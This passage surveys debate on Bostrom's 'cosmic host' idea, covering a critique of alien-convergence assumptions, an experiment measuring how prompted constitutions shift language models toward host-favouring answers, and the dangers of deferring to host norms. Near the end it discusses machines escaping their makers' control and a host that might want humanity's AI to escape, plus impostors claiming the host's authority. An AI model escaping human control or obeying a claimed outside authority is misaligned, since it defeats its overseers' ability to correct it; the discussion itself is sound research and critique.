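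This method probably works best for simple rules about life within a society, but contact involves dealings between societies. The discussion of *schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal* includes a suggestion that the common answer might be that stealing from outsiders is good, though a reply disputes this. Another objection is that aliens might judge by what makes a civilisation like theirs succeed, and theirs may be nothing like ours. A society whose members own nothing might never have thought about theft. Even a correct answer would only predict a civilisation's moral judgement, and a civilisation that condemns theft may still steal.

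### Whether alien minds would agree

In March 2026 a doctoral candidate at Goldsmiths, University of London, writing as ukc10014, published a long critique of the cosmic host idea on LessWrong. It sets out the assumptions that Bostrom's draft leaves implicit, each of which depends on the one before. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable way. Some must be able to coordinate over vast distances and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them.

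According to the critique, the rationality assumption is the most doubtful. Octopuses and dolphins are intelligent and well adapted, yet they have built no radio telescopes, perhaps because they never needed any. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues from such cases that evolution does not tend towards minds like ours. The critique also cites recent philosophical work that questions whether agents with very different goals would all seek resources and power. The critique undermines the inference from "advanced" to "reasons as we do", on which both prediction at a distance and Bostrom's epistemic ground depend, but it does not show that alien minds would fail to converge.

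Many advanced civilisations might also take no part in a host. The novelist Stanisław Lem imagined civilisations that merge into their surroundings when their complexity overwhelms them. Others might hide, or stay silent to avoid making younger societies too alike. Some might sleep for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient, then wake and reject what the rest had agreed. If the host includes only a small share of advanced civilisations, it has a weaker claim to speak for the cosmos, although it could still be dangerous to offend.

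The critique distinguishes a norm, which lasts because several parties expect each other to comply, from domination, in which one side imposes a rule because it can do so with almost no loss to itself. Contact between an older civilisation and a younger one could easily lead to domination. Neighbours might be able to check each other's conduct only near their shared border, so norms that arise from contact may reveal little about what happens deep inside a civilisation's territory.

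The critique tentatively proposes a minimal set of norms that cooperative civilisations might share:

- keep an accurate picture of the world;
- give every being that matters morally some weight;
- prevent extreme suffering first;
- cooperate with distant peers as far as one's choices are linked to theirs;
- avoid irreversible steps.

Accuracy and caution help almost any agent pursue its aims. Even human philosophers disagree about impartiality and the priority of suffering, and the critique acknowledges the disagreement about suffering. We should therefore be much less confident that aliens share these two values than that they value accuracy and caution.

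### Asking language models about the cosmic host

Bostrom suggests that superintelligence would understand cosmic norms better than humans do. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a project by the critique's author, tested how today's language models handle the idea of such norms. It began with 37 clauses modelled on an early constitution that the company Anthropic had written for its models. Six simulated delegates proposed amendments to each clause. Five represented human traditions, from Kant's ethics to the Kyoto School of Buddhist philosophy, and the sixth represented the cosmic host and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

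A language model then merged the amendments into two constitutions, one written with 10 per cent confidence in the host and the other with 90 per cent. The project page instead describes this setting as the sixth delegate's share of the vote, which ranged from 0 to 90 per cent.

Models read one of these constitutions, or none, and then answered 30 moral dilemmas that other models had written from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. Each dilemma offered an answer that favoured human welfare, one that favoured reducing suffering and one that favoured the host. Most tests were run three times, and a few only once.

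Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's side in 18 per cent of cases, the two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus in 3 to 7 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 in at most 11 per cent. The 90 per cent constitution raised the figure by 17 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 12 for its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only 3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The figure fell for GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 4.5 moved 18 points away from human welfare, but nearly all of that shift went to reducing suffering.

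Each of the 30 dilemmas is worth 3.3 points, so the change in Gemini 3 Pro amounts to about five dilemmas. The change in Claude Opus 4.6 amounts to about one, which could easily be chance.

The author also wrote a constitution that didn't mention aliens, simulations or human welfare, and kept only the idea of choosing a policy as if for all similar agents. This version moved both Gemini models by about 25 points, more than the cosmic version did. The author infers that these models respond to the structure of the argument and not merely to its cosmic vocabulary. But this constitution also left out a clause that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering. That clause had turned several models against the host in a dilemma about trillions of suffering simulated beings, so leaving it out may explain part of the change.

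Answers to a separate set of 81 questions about problems like Newcomb's give some support to the author's reading. After Gemini 3 Pro read the 90 per cent constitution, its answers moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory, while GPT-5.1's moved 6. One version of the open model OLMo 3.1 moved towards the host on the dilemmas but away from evidential reasoning on these questions, which suggests it was reacting to the wording.

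In longer conversations, the models criticised the host better than they defended it. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated the idea, the one told to be slightly more sympathetic had given up by about turn 24. Two copies of the older Claude Opus 3 agreed rapturously for more than a dozen turns before returning to technical matters. In a panel of three models, Gemini twice treated the 10 per cent constitution as if it expressed 90 per cent confidence, and the other two corrected it.

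The author calls the work exploratory and stresses that the samples were small. The constitutions were only included in the prompt, and training a model on them might have had a different effect. Models also wrote most of the materials, so the tests may partly measure how models respond to science fiction written by other models. The author did not examine the reasoning behind the models' answers to the dilemmas. The author suggests repeating the test with a constitution of similar length and structure, subtly scrambled so that it no longer contains a coherent argument from decision theory. If that changed Gemini's answers as much, the structure of the argument would not be the cause.

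Even with better controls, such experiments could only show how written principles affect what particular models say, not what the host wants. The models learned from human writing, so even if they all agreed on a cosmic norm, their agreement would reflect human opinion and would not be independent evidence from another kind of mind. The results are more useful as a warning about commitments. The same constitution affected models from different companies very differently, so the text of a civilisation's norms may be a poor guide to what its machines will do.

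### When the host's norms are bad

A civilisation committed to respecting reasonable values judges for itself whether others are willing to live by terms that everyone could accept. If it defers completely to its host's norms, it gives up that test, which matters only if those norms would fail it.

Bostrom lists several ways in which the host could divide influence over its norms, such as giving each civilisation one vote or basing votes on energy, seniority or power. He says we should not insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us. But if votes follow power, the strongest members could adopt a rule that lets them displace young civilisations. A young civilisation might submit because it had no choice, and under Rawls's criterion of reciprocity, such consent does not make the terms reasonable. A commenter on *acausal normalcy* would give the norms of more powerful beings more weight,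 though slightly less than in proportion to their power. This is hard to defend morally, though it may be prudent.

Bostrom's appendix considers a more troubling case, in which most of the host's members are machines that escaped their makers' control, and such machines usually end up with the same goal. The host might then prefer that humanity's machine escape too. If escaped machines instead had many competing goals, the host might want humanity to keep control. Bostrom doesn't recommend letting the machine escape, but a civilisation that deferred to the host on every question would have no grounds to refuse if the host wanted this.

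Deference also makes a civilisation vulnerable to impostors. If it is known to obey the host, any stranger can gain power over it by claiming to speak for the host. In one of the recorded debates, Gemini called this the "False God Exploit".

A civilisation could avoid most of these dangers by following cosmic norms that would have it take less or protect more, and refusing any that would have it treat others worse than its own minimum allows. If it had promised to leave weaker neighbours a tenth of the resources, the host could persuade it to leave a fifth but not to leave nothing. Being too generous would lose it some resources, but it could not bring back a neighbour it had destroyed on the host's orders.

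One-way deference does not protect a civilisation from a host that punishes refusal, and Bostrom might regard it as the stubbornness he warns against. But it helps if there is no host, or if older civilisations have never agreed on anything. A civilisation that had kept its own minimum would then still have a rule for its first meeting, while one that had planned only to obey would have none.
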